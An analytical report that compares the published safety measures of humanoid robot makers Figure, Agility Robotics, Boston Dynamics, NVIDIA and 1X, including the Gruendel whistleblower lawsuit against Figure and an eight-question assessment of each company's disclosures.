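Robert Gruendel, who led product safety at Figure, announced the Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety on LinkedIn in late January 2025. *Figure AI intends to ship 100,000 humanoids by 2029* (Culverhouse, 2025) reports that Figure was building the center at its headquarters in Sunnyvale. Gruendel wanted it to establish "an industry bar-raising safety validation program". At about the same time, Adcock announced that Figure planned to ship 100,000 humanoids within four years. The company then had two commercial customers: BMW, to which it had shipped its Figure 02 model in late 2024, and a large American company it did not name.

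Figure intended the center to test its own robots and develop standards that humanoids would have to meet before working alongside people. The planned tests, listed in heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*, covered the robot's stability when standing and moving, its recognition of people and animals, its ability to move out of the way to avoid injuring someone, and the behaviour of the AI that controls it.

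Gruendel also wanted certification to depend on where a robot works. He argued that testing a sensor that detects people to an office-equipment standard is not enough if the robot will work outdoors or in a harsh factory, where dust and vibration can make the sensor fail even if it worked in the laboratory. The same reasoning applies to Figure's later move from factories to homes, where a robot has to notice a toddler or a sleeping cat.

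The most unusual part of the announcement was Figure's promise to publish quarterly reports on its safety progress, including failures. On that schedule, it would have published about seven by 6 December 2026. Web searches that day found none, nor any test results or draft standards from the center. The searches did not cover Figure's own website, so a report could exist there, although a humanoid maker's list of its own failures would probably have attracted press coverage.

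### Safety features of Figure 03 and the Helix 2.5 trials

Figure launched its third model, Figure 03, in October 2025 and aimed it at homes. It is lighter than Figure 02 and has softer textiles, as Lyons-Cunha notes in *Figure AI*. *Figure AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia entry, also lists foam of several densities, touch sensors that detect forces as small as three grams, and a battery certified under UN38.3. To be certified, lithium batteries have to pass United Nations transport tests for conditions such as vibration, low pressure and short circuits. The certificate is worth having because a battery fire in a home would be very serious, but it doesn't cover how the robot moves.

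Foam and lower weight do reduce the harm from a collision, though by less than one might expect. In the simplest model of an impact, which treats the contact as a spring, the peak force is

F = v√(mk)

where v is the speed of the arm, m is the mass behind the blow and k is the stiffness of the contact. Padding lowers k, but the force falls only with its square root. To cut the force to a twentieth by padding alone, Figure would have to make the contact 400 times softer. Slowing the arm to a twentieth of its speed would have the same effect. A buyer would therefore learn more from a speed limit, and from evidence that the limit holds when the software fails, than from a description of the foam.

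Figure's newer results measure performance. On 17 September 2026 it published trials of Helix 2.5, in which its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Figure used a fairly strict rule, counting a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. But the success rate doesn't show how the other 44% ended. A robot that left a towel half folded and one that stumbled into the person watching it would both count as failures, and the reports that Figure promised in January 2025 could have shown the difference.

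Figure employs people to work on safety. Contrary Research lists safety as one of the company's five areas of product development, along with hardware, unit cost, volume manufacturing and AI. Figure AI's undated job advertisement, *Robotic Safety Engineer*, mentions risk analysis, functional testing and compliance with industry standards. Neither source specifies how safe a robot must be before Figure sells it.

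### What Gruendel alleges

Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Gruendel filed his complaint on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. His lawyers say it may be among the first whistleblower cases about the safety of humanoid robots, according to Notebookcheck. Figure denies the allegations, and no court is known to have tested them. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its AI incident monitor, repeats the news reports' claims, so it is not separate evidence for them.

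Gruendel says he found in his first week, in October 2024, that Figure had no formal safety procedures for the robots, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. The only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor whose experience was in chip manufacturing. Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved Gruendel's safety roadmap, but they also "expressed a dislike of written product requirements", according to the complaint, as quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. If true, this would be a serious obstacle to any safety framework, because a framework's thresholds are written requirements. Gruendel's safety meetings with Adcock eventually went from weekly to quarterly, according to Futurism.

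Early in 2025 Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in homes. According to the complaint, as summarised in Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), Gruendel was worried because the robots could not reliably sense people nearby and had not completed the certifications they needed to work fully autonomously. He wrote a second roadmap, for homes, and says that Adcock skipped the meeting about it and ignored a shorter version. Around the same time, Gruendel publicly announced the center and said that its planned tests would cover recognising people. A company can reasonably set up a test programme because a function does not work yet, but readers of the announcement could not have known how much work Figure still had to do.

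In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard Figure 02 could hit. He alleges that it moved at "super-human speed" and produced a force twenty times the threshold of pain, which matters because standards for robots that work near people limit contact force. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull, which implies that he put the fracture force at less than about ten times the pain threshold. Outsiders can't check either ratio without the force in newtons and the reference values he used. The force needed to fracture a skull varies a good deal with the bone struck and the size and hardness of the object.

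Even if his numbers are right, an impact test measures how hard an arm can hit, not how likely it is to hit someone. Many ordinary factory robots could kill a person, so their owners keep them behind fences. The more worrying allegation is that Figure's employees stood close to the robots without barriers, training or dependable emergency stops. Gruendel says he told Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, got no reply, and then urged Edelberg to move staff away from the robots immediately.

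Gruendel describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing the employee beside it and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (about 6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door. He alleges that another time, a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. He says Figure had no system for tracking near misses like these. Without one, the company could hardly have compiled the list of failures it had promised to publish.

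Gruendel then pushed for an emergency stop to protect staff near the robots. He alleges that Figure cooperated at first but later gave up on having the stop certified, and that the company removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. According to the law firm DDG's account of the complaint, *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), nobody responsible for safety had approved the removal. Certification matters because people rely on an emergency stop when other safeguards have failed, and an untested one may give them false confidence.

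Gruendel's allegation most relevant to safety frameworks is that Edelberg cut back a safety roadmap Gruendel had prepared for prospective investors, who had liked it. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Gruendel warned against cutting a plan that two prospective investors had seen, and told the company's leaders that the change "could be interpreted as fraudulent". Kalil writes that the cuts came after the funding round had closed. *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* announced that round, worth more than $1 billion, on 16 September 2025. Gruendel had left two weeks earlier, so his account can be right only if the investors had committed their money well before the announcement, which would not be unusual.

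### Figure's denial and the state of the case

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel "for poor performance" and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says that when Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, it cited a "change in business direction". The two explanations don't necessarily conflict, since employers often give a departing employee a softer reason than the real one.

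His last review is harder for Figure to explain. On 29 July, which he says was the day after the impact test, a vice president told him he was getting a $10,000 annual raise and praised his "continued growth and impact". Figure would have to show what went wrong in the next five weeks, or that the review was too generous. Gruendel says what changed was the number and detail of his written warnings.

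Some of Gruendel's public statements help Figure. On 30 June 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that the company's "safety-forward approach" consistently put the highest risks first, and that he believed its battery was the safest on the humanoid market. The post was about the battery, and the impact test came later. Still, by his own account, he had been raising concerns about missing procedures since October 2024. Either the complaint overstates the problems or the post left out a great deal, and a reader at the time could not have told which.

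Searches on 6 December 2026 found no docket, ruling or settlement, so it is unclear whether the case is still open. *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock published that day by Modern Robotics & A.I., still lists the safety lawsuit among its topics, along with his promise of robots that can work for hours in unfamiliar homes.

The court might decide the case without ruling on whether Figure's robots were safe. DDG describes three claims, all under Californian law: retaliation against an employee who disclosed a suspected breach of the law, retaliation for complaining about working conditions, and wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy. The second carries a presumption in Gruendel's favour because Figure dismissed him within 90 days of his complaints, but Figure can rebut it with evidence. All three claims depend on why Figure dismissed him. For the first, Gruendel must have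 reasonably believed he was reporting a violation, so he could win even if the robots were safer than he thought. Figure could win by proving that it dismissed him for poor performance. If the two sides settle, the roadmaps and test records may stay private.

### Why nobody outside can tell whether the plan was weakened

If Gruendel is right, Figure had a detailed safety plan, used it to reassure investors and weakened it, and the public learned of this only because a dismissed employee sued. Even if Figure is right that it never weakened the plan, it has no published version to show, so a factory manager considering its robots can't check either side's account.

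When OpenAI dropped its "medium risk" rule, critics could compare both versions. Figure may have had good reasons for any changes to its roadmap. Engineers drop a certification when a redesign makes it unnecessary, or replace a test that measures the wrong thing. A company that has published a dated plan can explain such changes when it makes them, before anyone accuses it of hiding something.

Showing a safety plan to investors is a poor substitute for making it public. Investors usually see such plans in confidence and before they invest, and they gain if the product reaches the market early. If Gruendel's account is accurate, the investors' approval of the plan did not keep it in place. The people most at risk from a weaker plan were Figure's own staff and, later, the families who would live with the robots.

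Figure could publish the important parts without helping its competitors much. Publishing a rule such as "no arm moves faster than a stated speed within reach of a person" would not reveal how the company builds the arm or trains Helix.

### Figure's answers to the eight questions

These answers draw on the January 2025 announcement, coverage of Figure's later models and the searches of 6 December 2026. The searches left out Figure's own website, so "no" means that none of these sources contains an answer. Internal plans described in the lawsuit do not count.

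1. Severe risks: partly. The center's planned tests imply concern about falls, collisions and failures to notice people or animals. Figure did not say which injuries it would treat as severe.
2. Thresholds set in advance: no. The highest acceptable contact force, or the highest acceptable rate of missing a person, would be a natural place to start.
3. Tests and their timing: partly. Figure named the subjects of its tests but gave no methods or pass marks. Its quarterly schedule was for reports, and it did not promise to test every new version of Helix before release.
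4. Safeguards tied to results: no. The foam on Figure 03 is a useful safeguard, but no published test result triggers it.
5. Conditions for stopping or withholding a product: no. Figure has set public targets for shipping robots but no public conditions for holding them back.
6. Protection from theft and takeover: no. The center's announced tests did not cover this, although a stranger in control of a home robot would have cameras and hands inside the house.
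7. Responsibility and outside review: no. In early 2025 outsiders could at least identify Gruendel as the person in charge of safety, and Figure invited suggestions from customers and the public. It did not give him published authority to stop a release or commit to an independent review, and it announced no protected way for staff to report that the company had weakened a safeguard.
8. Results and revisions: promised, but not found. Figure has published how often Helix 2.5 finishes household tasks. The failure reports would need to cover at least falls, unwanted contacts and emergency stops, with the number of hours the robots worked, so that readers could work out a rate.

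## Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and NVIDIA: published engineering safety measures

Gruendel alleges in his lawsuit that Figure gave up on certifying an emergency stop. Agility Robotics, an American company whose Digit humanoid moves plastic bins in warehouses and factories, has published the history of its own emergency stop, including early versions that weren't good enough. Agility, Boston Dynamics and NVIDIA all present safety mainly as machine engineering, in which the robot should detect a person and stop in a controlled way, and an outside party should check how reliably it does so. They publish much less about what happens when the machine works perfectly but the AI model produces a bad plan.

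### Digit's emergency stop, from a remote button to an onboard computer

Agility grew out of a robotics laboratory at Oregon State University, where safety was "far from a priority" because only researchers used the robots. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, this changed when the company began selling Digit and met the stricter rules of customers such as Amazon.

On the third generation of Digit, the only functional safety measure was a remote emergency stop, which helped only if a person saw the danger and pressed the button in time. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot. This created a new hazard, because Digit fell over when communication with the controller failed. Digit is dynamically stable, which means it must actively balance to stay upright.

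In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced that it had moved Digit's safety controller onto the robot, along with adding a stop button to its body and a more dependable way of sending stop signals between its parts. The new controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a dedicated industrial computer that can intervene if Digit's main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. Digit also gained a "category 1" stop, which is triggered when someone presses the button or the robot loses communication. The motors keep their power until the robot has come to a controlled halt, and then the power goes off. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this lets Digit stop without falling over.

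The PLC's safety functions meet performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. This is the second-highest of five grades in a standard for machine controls, and it requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in a million per hour. A function that only just met the grade could fail about once in 114 years on one robot working continuously, but about seven times a year across a thousand robots working 20 hours a day. A failure would hurt someone only if a person needed the function at that moment. Customers can make this estimate for Digit because the grade specifies a maximum failure rate.

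Agility considered even these measures "still not enough to guarantee the safety of people" near the robot. It has kept every Digit in the field inside a workcell, an area behind physical barriers. Customers dislike workcells because they take up space and limit what the robot can do. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said nobody could put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needed its own plexiglass walls (quoted in Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026).

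### How Digit 5 should react to a person

On 15 September 2026, Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a robot meant to work without those walls, in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). By "cooperative safety" Agility means that the robot shares a space with people but stays at a safe distance from them, so the term does not cover handing a box to a colleague. The distance matters because Digit 5 is about 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

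AI software on Digit 5's onboard NVIDIA computer continuously checks sensor data for people. When it detects someone, the robot can move out of the way, stop, or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. The robot also uses lights and sounds to warn people when it is about to move. An independent safety controller can intervene without a cloud connection, so these reactions do not depend on Arc, the software that coordinates the fleet.

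A robot that is sitting has less far to fall if it then loses power, but sitting down takes time. Agility's essay and the launch coverage by Claims Journal, Tangermann and MoveTheNeedle.news do not give the distance at which each response begins or the time it takes, and they do not describe the robot slowing down before it stops. A customer's safety engineer would need those distances and times to work out whether Digit 5 can finish sitting before someone walking briskly reaches it.

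For larger fleets, Agility is working with FORT Robotics, a company that makes industrial safety equipment. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the work will include a handheld device for stopping a robot and systems that give the robot information its own sensors can't. These systems could help at blind corners, where a robot can't see a person until very late.

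### Which of Digit's safety functions have outside approval

Two months after Digit 5's launch, MoveTheNeedle.news still described cooperative safety as a development objective, though the launch headline could easily suggest that the robot already works among people. Agility expects to give early customers access in the first half of 2027 and to make the robot generally available by the end of that year. The logistics company GXO will start with Digit 4 at two new sites and switch to Digit 5 later.

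Digit has one outside approval, which comes from a test laboratory recognised by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, and covers Digit on one customer's production line. Agility Robotics also says in *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* that it built the robot to comply with six sets of standards, including ISO 10218 for industrial robots. The approval is stronger evidence because a manufacturer can claim compliance without an outside check.

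| Function | Status in early December 2026 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Digit as part of a production line | Approved by an OSHA-recognised laboratory | One customer's line |
| Onboard safety PLC | In use, at performance level d according to Automation World | Digit robots behind barriers |
| Category 1 stop | In use | Digit robots behind barriers |
| Detection of people by AI | In development, with inspection and outside certification to follow | Digit 5 |
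| Work without barriers | Planned, with early access in the first half of 2027 | Digit 5 in industrial sites |
| FORT's stop device and external sensing | Planned for 2027 | Digit 5 fleets |

Agility also points to more than 65,000 hours of operation. This experience is useful, but it can't establish a failure rate as low as performance level d requires. If a function works for n hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Even a perfect record over 65,000 hours would therefore rule out only rates above one failure in about 22,000 hours, and the limit for performance level d is 46 times stricter. Engineers have to calculate such low rates from the design and the known reliability of its components. The robots also worked those hours behind barriers, so the record shows little about how well a new detection system will find people.

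Agility has strong financial reasons to remove the barriers soon. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $140 million on revenue of about $1.8 million, and its orders for Digit 5, worth more than $300 million, depend on the robot meeting agreed features and specifications. These pressures are a reason to wait for Digit 5's outside certification.

### Atlas stops at two metres

Boston Dynamics, which belongs to the carmaker Hyundai, builds the Atlas humanoid for factories and warehouses. Atlas is 1.9 metres tall, weighs 90 kilograms and can repeatedly lift 30 kilograms. Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) has two entries under "Safety System", "Fenceless guarding" and "Human detection". Fenceless guarding uses sensors instead of a fence. Boston Dynamics says in its product announcement that Atlas detects people and vehicles and pauses when someone walks within a certain radius. The robot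 also has padding and few places where it could trap a finger.

Mario Bollini, Boston Dynamics' director of human-robot interaction, gave more detail in a webinar that The Robot Report announced for 22 July 2026. When a person comes within two metres, Atlas should turn its head towards them, blink a light and probably pause. Within one metre, it should start to make itself safe. It could slowly lower itself, put down what it is holding or stand still, depending on the task and how close the person is.

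A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers the metre between the two boundaries in about 0.6 seconds and reaches the robot about 0.6 seconds later. Atlas could pause in that time, but it could hardly lower itself slowly or set down a 30-kilogram part. If it fell over, a robot of this height could also hit someone nearly two metres away, so the outer boundary leaves almost no margin.

Bollini said that Boston Dynamics set out to build a "certifiable" system, which does not mean the system has been certified. He called the two-metre boundary deliberately conservative and expects to loosen it as the algorithms improve. That may be reasonable, but in its product announcement the company did not explain what evidence would justify a smaller distance, or how often the detection system may miss a person. A safety case would be a natural place to explain both. Boston Dynamics (2024) announced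 that its joint research with the Toyota Research Institute would include safety cases for new humanoid abilities, so the company is familiar with the idea.

The webinar speakers also argued that people are safe and comfortable around a robot when they can predict what it will do next. Yet Boston Dynamics is exploring large language models to make its robots' behavior less scripted, and it has partnered with Google DeepMind to help Atlas learn tasks faster. Lights and head movements can signal a robot's next action, but they are less useful if the model changes the plan just after the signal.

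### Where Atlas may work and what customers may do with it

Boston Dynamics describes Atlas as an industrial machine, not a home companion. It gave the robot a large, strong body for heavy, repetitive factory work. Keeping Atlas out of homes means its software doesn't have to handle many of the hardest safety cases, such as toddlers and pets.

Boston Dynamics says its terms of sale forbid customers to use its products as weapons or to harm or intimidate any person or animal. It developed these rules for Spot, its four-legged robot. CBS News reported in *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics* that when Spot went on general sale in 2020, the terms warned that it was "not certified safe for in-home use" and not intended for use near children.

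Boston Dynamics' *Spot terms and conditions of lease* (2023) excludes from warranty cover any defects caused by abusing the robot or operating it outside its intended uses. According to NDTV, the company said in 2020 that it could also take the stronger step of refusing to renew the licence of a customer who broke the conditions, and the robot would eventually deactivate. This resembles closing a chatbot user's account, but it works more slowly and only if Boston Dynamics learns about the misuse.

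A general web search for Boston Dynamics' terms in early December 2026 returned documents for Spot and the *Orbit Terms and Conditions of Subscription* (2024), which covers the company's fleet software, but none for Atlas. Terms for Atlas may exist that this search missed. Boston Dynamics is starting with selected customers and may write the conditions into individual contracts, which the people working beside Atlas would be unlikely to see.

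### NVIDIA's Halos and its inspection lab

NVIDIA supplies the computer for Digit 5's detection system. In June 2026, the company extended its Halos safety products from self-driving cars to robots (Wang, 2026, *Nvidia targets robot safety as humanoids edge toward factory floors*). Halos combines hardware, software and an inspection service.

NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer keeps its safety functions apart from the AI. It has a "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run AI models. If a model crashes or produces an absurd command, the island can still send a stop signal. NVIDIA describes the island as capable of safety integrity level 3, which requires a dangerous failure rate below one per ten million hours. That description applies only to the component, and a robot built around it could still miss level 3 if its maker connected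 it badly or paired it with an unreliable sensor.

Halos can also use cameras mounted in a building. AI software tracks people and vehicles through these cameras and reports events, such as a worker entering a loading area. A separate program discards reports that arrive too late, and the safety island then decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off some of its onboard safeguards.

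NVIDIA's example of when to switch off a safeguard involves an autonomous forklift, not a humanoid. Inside a trailer, the forklift keeps stopping because its sensors register the walls and cargo as obstacles. If the building's cameras show that nobody is in the loading area, Halos mutes the forklift's onboard safety system, then restores it as soon as a worker walks in. If a camera missed the worker, that person would be less protected than if the onboard system had stayed on, so NVIDIA adds a monitor that restores the onboard safeguards when it detects blocked cameras, lost connections or scenes unlike those in the AI's training. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept for this example.

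NVIDIA's inspection service, the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, checks at a robot maker's request whether a product correctly integrates Halos and meets requirements for functional safety, AI safety and cybersecurity. NVIDIA's experts then issue a report and a certificate, which the maker takes to an outside certifier such as TÜV SÜD or UL Solutions for approval of the whole system. Agility is using the lab to inspect Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against two functional safety standards, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, and a technical report on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TR 5469.

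NVIDIA has a commercial interest in approving products that contain its own computers. The lab's accreditation by ANAB, an American accreditation body, and the final check by another company both reduce this conflict of interest. Boston Dynamics is one of the lab's 43 members, but a company can join without having passed an inspection.

In its account of the lab, NVIDIA does not mention publishing the inspection reports, and it shares its technical note on using IGX and Halos for safety only under a confidentiality agreement. A factory worker could therefore learn that a robot has a certificate but not how often its detection system missed someone. Halos also does not establish whether NVIDIA's frontier AI risk assessment covers GR00T, its family of humanoid models.

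### Better evidence than a frontier framework, for fewer dangers

These engineering measures have two advantages over the frontier frameworks of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. First, performance level d sets a maximum failure rate for a safeguard, which an outsider can dispute, while the frontier frameworks set none. Second, outside approval is a normal step in selling industrial machinery, whereas OpenAI itself decided which protections were sufficient when it found that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. Agility and NVIDIA help write the standards for robots like Digit, but neither can rewrite a standard alone.

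However, the failure rates mostly describe breakdowns, such as a faulty circuit or a lost signal. The AI software can fail to recognise a worker kneeling behind a pallet even when the camera and computer work perfectly. In its essay, Agility calls for developers to measure how well AI safety functions perform and to identify why they fail. Published results of such measurements for Digit 5 would be more informative than the grade of its computer.

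Detecting people also doesn't prevent an unsafe plan from causing harm later. If Digit puts a heavy bin on the edge of a high shelf while nobody is near, its safety controller won't intervene, but the bin may fall on someone an hour after the robot has left. DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks at least test models for this kind of semantic safety.

Misuse gets little attention outside Boston Dynamics' terms of use. An independent controller that the operator can't disable could prevent them from driving a robot into a person, but it would not stop an authorised user from ordering the robot to wreck equipment or film colleagues without their knowledge.

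The safety of software updates is harder to judge. Boston Dynamics says that it can adapt Atlas to a new application in less than a day, and it can copy a task learned by one robot to the whole fleet at once. Repeating a full certification for every task would be impractical. The best argument for an independent safety controller is that it makes repeat certification unnecessary, because a new skill cannot override the stop. But the argument fails if the new task changes the danger. A two-metre boundary designed for a robot carrying a plastic bin may be too small when the same robot carries a long steel bar, so someone has to check whether the old safety assumptions still hold for each new task.

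Agility comes closest to recognising this problem. It wants developers to monitor deployed robots for unanticipated situations and for model drift, a decline in an AI model's performance as conditions change. It does not say in its essay how large a decline would make it withdraw an update or put robots back behind barriers.

### The three companies' answers to the eight questions

"Not found" in the table means that neither the documents described above nor searches in early December 2026 provided an answer. The searches did not cover Agility's filings with the US securities regulator, where it may disclose more after listing its shares in November 2026. The answers for NVIDIA cover only Halos.

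| Question | Agility Robotics | Boston Dynamics | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Severe risks | Partly: falls, collisions and AI failures, without ranking them | Partly: people coming too close, and use as a weapon | Partly: hardware faults, blocked cameras and unfamiliar scenes |
| 2. Thresholds set in advance | Partly: a failure rate for the safety PLC, none found for AI | Partly: distances of two metres and one metre, with no failure rate found | Partly: grades for components, none found for a robot's AI model |
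| 3. Tests and their timing | Partly: inspection before Digit 5's certification, no schedule found for updates | Not found | Partly: inspection before final certification, no schedule found for updates |
| 4. Safeguards tied to results | Partly: barriers remain until Digit can work safely without them, but no pass mark found | Not found | Partly: a detected camera problem restores onboard safeguards |
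| 5. Stopping or withholding a product | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| 6. Theft and takeover | Partly: safety decisions stay on the robot, and the lab inspects cybersecurity | Partly: outside security audit and user permissions for Orbit | Partly: encrypted sensor links and cybersecurity inspections |
| 7. Responsibility and outside review | Partly: outside approval on one production line, no named decision-maker found | Partly: membership of NVIDIA's lab, no completed review found | Partly: an accredited lab and outside certifiers, who do not publish criticism as part of the process |
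| 8. Results and revisions | Partly: a frank history of design changes, no test results found | Not found | Not found |

Agility could improve its answers to the second and fifth questions without changing its plans. It intends to move Digit from factories to the back rooms of hospitals and shops, then to public areas and eventually homes, and it says the later stages will require more evidence of safety. If Agility published the evidence required for each move before making it, customers could see whether Digit was ready for the next setting.

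## 1X and Tesla: what is disclosed about robots intended for homes

1X is starting with homes, while Agility plans to bring Digit into homes last, once it has evidence from factories, hospitals and shops. 1X began in Norway in 2014 as Halodi Robotics (Segal, 2025, *1X*) and sells a humanoid called NEO for household chores. Notebookcheck counts Tesla's Optimus among NEO's competitors as a household helper, but Tesla intends to supply industrial customers first. 1X has described NEO's safeguards in some detail, mainly the ones built into its body and the limits on who can look through its cameras. Tesla's recent statements about Optimus mostly cover production, hands and durability.

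### How NEO's body limits injuries

NEO is about 1.68 metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, a third of Atlas's weight and less than a quarter of Digit 5's. Its low weight matters most when it falls, and *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) notes that it sometimes does. On its product page, 1X also lists a soft body of lattice-shaped polymer, covers that stop the joints from trapping a finger, and a "tendon drive", in which motors move the joints by pulling on cords.

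Many robots instead use small, fast motors with high-ratio gears. Pushing such an arm away means spinning the motor through the gears, which make its inertia feel larger by the square of the gear ratio, or 10,000 times larger at a ratio of 100 to 1. Segal writes that Halodi rejected these gears partly for this reason. A low-inertia arm gives way more easily when someone is in its path and has less mass behind it if it hits them.

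Speed can undo much of this benefit. 1X lists top speeds of 8 metres a second for NEO's hands, 6.2 for running and 1.4 for walking. At a full run, NEO would carry about 20 times as much kinetic energy as at a walk. Merritt describes the robot as slow-moving, and it would rarely need to run in a kitchen. But 1X doesn't list a reduced speed limit for use near people, so a buyer can't tell whether a dependable limit or just a software setting keeps NEO slow.

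1X's most specific safety figure is a value below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a measure from car crash tests:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here a is the head's average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity, and testers pick the interval that gives the highest result. American crash-test rules allow up to 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for a dummy of a one-year-old. A value below 250 would be reassuring if it covered NEO's hardest blow, but 1X published the figure without stating how fast the robot was moving, which part of it struck the head, or who ran the test. Almost any robot could score below 250 with a gentle tap. The measure also ignores whatever the robot is holding, so a low score for a padded hand does not show that the robot is safe when it holds a kitchen knife.

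NEO's tendons wear out. 1X rates the drive for two million cycles at normal load but only 100,000 at three times that load, with replacement in a one-day service. A tendon that snaps while NEO is carrying a pan could hurt someone, and 1X's specifications do not mention whether the robot monitors wear or stops heavy work before a tendon fails. Segal reports that in manufacturing, 1X uses failure mode and effects analysis, a method from the car industry in which engineers ask how each part could fail and what would follow.

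1X discloses less about any safeguard against the AI's own mistakes. It writes in *NEO Factory* (2026) that NEO's onboard NVIDIA computer runs AI for "safety-critical functions, perception, reasoning, and decision-making". 1X does not mention a separate safety controller like Digit's there or on its product page. NEO may still have one. If it doesn't, a single fault could both cause a dangerous movement and prevent the robot from stopping.

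### What happens when a 1X employee takes control

For chores that NEO has not learned, the owner can schedule a session in "Expert Mode", in which an employee wearing a virtual reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and controls its body. The employee can also hear what the robot hears, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) reports that these operators work in the United States and cannot take control without the owner's approval. The lights around NEO's ears change colour while an operator is active. Ynetnews' *NEO* explains that owners can also choose when operators may connect.

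These rules are sensible, but they mostly protect the owner. An owner who has approved a session for Tuesday afternoon may be at work when it starts, while a babysitter and two children are at home. The babysitter and children will see the lights change but may not know what the colour means. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that people who buy NEO are "OK with that social contract", under which the company gets data to improve the product, but the babysitter has not agreed to anything.

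1X also lets owners mark no-go areas, which The Robot Report describes as places the robot will never enter. Its cameras could still see into a no-go bedroom through an open door. Another privacy feature blurs people in the operator's view. This can conflict with physical safety, because an operator moving a heavy pot needs to see exactly where a toddler is and which way the child is facing. The Robot Report mentions blurring only faces, while Unpublished describes blurring people. The difference matters because blurring only the face would hide less of the child from the operator.

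A human operator probably recognises household dangers better than current AI models do, but the network adds a delay. If the picture reaches the operator 0.2 seconds late, a hand moving at one metre a second travels 20 centimetres before the operator can see the danger. The connection can also fail. Digit then comes to a controlled halt, but 1X does not explain in NEO's specifications or launch statement what NEO does if the connection drops while it is holding hot soup.

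### How many NEOs are in homes

1X has published the number of pre-orders for its home robot, NEO, but not the number of robots in use. It received 10,000 within five days of the launch on 28 October 2025. By 30 April 2026 it had started full-scale production in Hayward, California, but it was giving priority to employees, who would test the robots at home. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that the company planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year. A brief web search in early December 2026 found no count of NEOs in customers' homes.

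It is also unclear how much of the work operators do. At launch, DroneXL (2025) reported that every chore needed an operator, and Merritt confirms that NEO did nothing autonomously in the Wall Street Journal's test. 1X has since worked on the software and the hands. In January 2026, 1X (2026) announced an AI model meant to let NEO attempt any request, even with objects it had never encountered. But in July, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese site IT168, cited Wired's finding that engineers had preprogrammed or remotely controlled some movements in a new demonstration. In October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра still described NEO as working under an operator in a headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026).

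1X writes on its website that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that owners can schedule an expert to help with chores it hasn't learned. A robot that turns off the lights by itself but needs help with the laundry could fit both descriptions. It would be more useful for 1X to report operator minutes per hour of work for each type of chore.

The trials in employees' homes are a good idea, because a real flat has loose rugs and narrow doorways that a laboratory may lack. But employees know the robot better than customers will, and they may be more forgiving. Børnich writes that 1X will keep improving the product "until it's ready for the general audience", but he doesn't give a criterion for "ready", such as a maximum number of falls per thousand hours.

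The January model makes this harder to judge. If NEO will attempt anything its owner asks, 1X cannot test every task in advance, and what the robot refuses to do matters as much as what it can do. In the opening summary of its announcement, 1X does not mention refusing dangerous requests, such as pouring drain cleaner into a kettle. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) calls NEO the "safest" humanoid on earth and promises new abilities with every software update, so a family's robot may behave quite differently next year from when they bought it. It does not promise to repeat any safety test before an update.

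### Pre-order terms and privacy policy

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to personal, domestic use and forbid buyers to resell it. They name no forbidden tasks and set no rules about children, incident reports or software updates. They also describe 1X's specifications as "no more than a general illustration" and not a warranty. This disclaimer also applies to the HIC figure.

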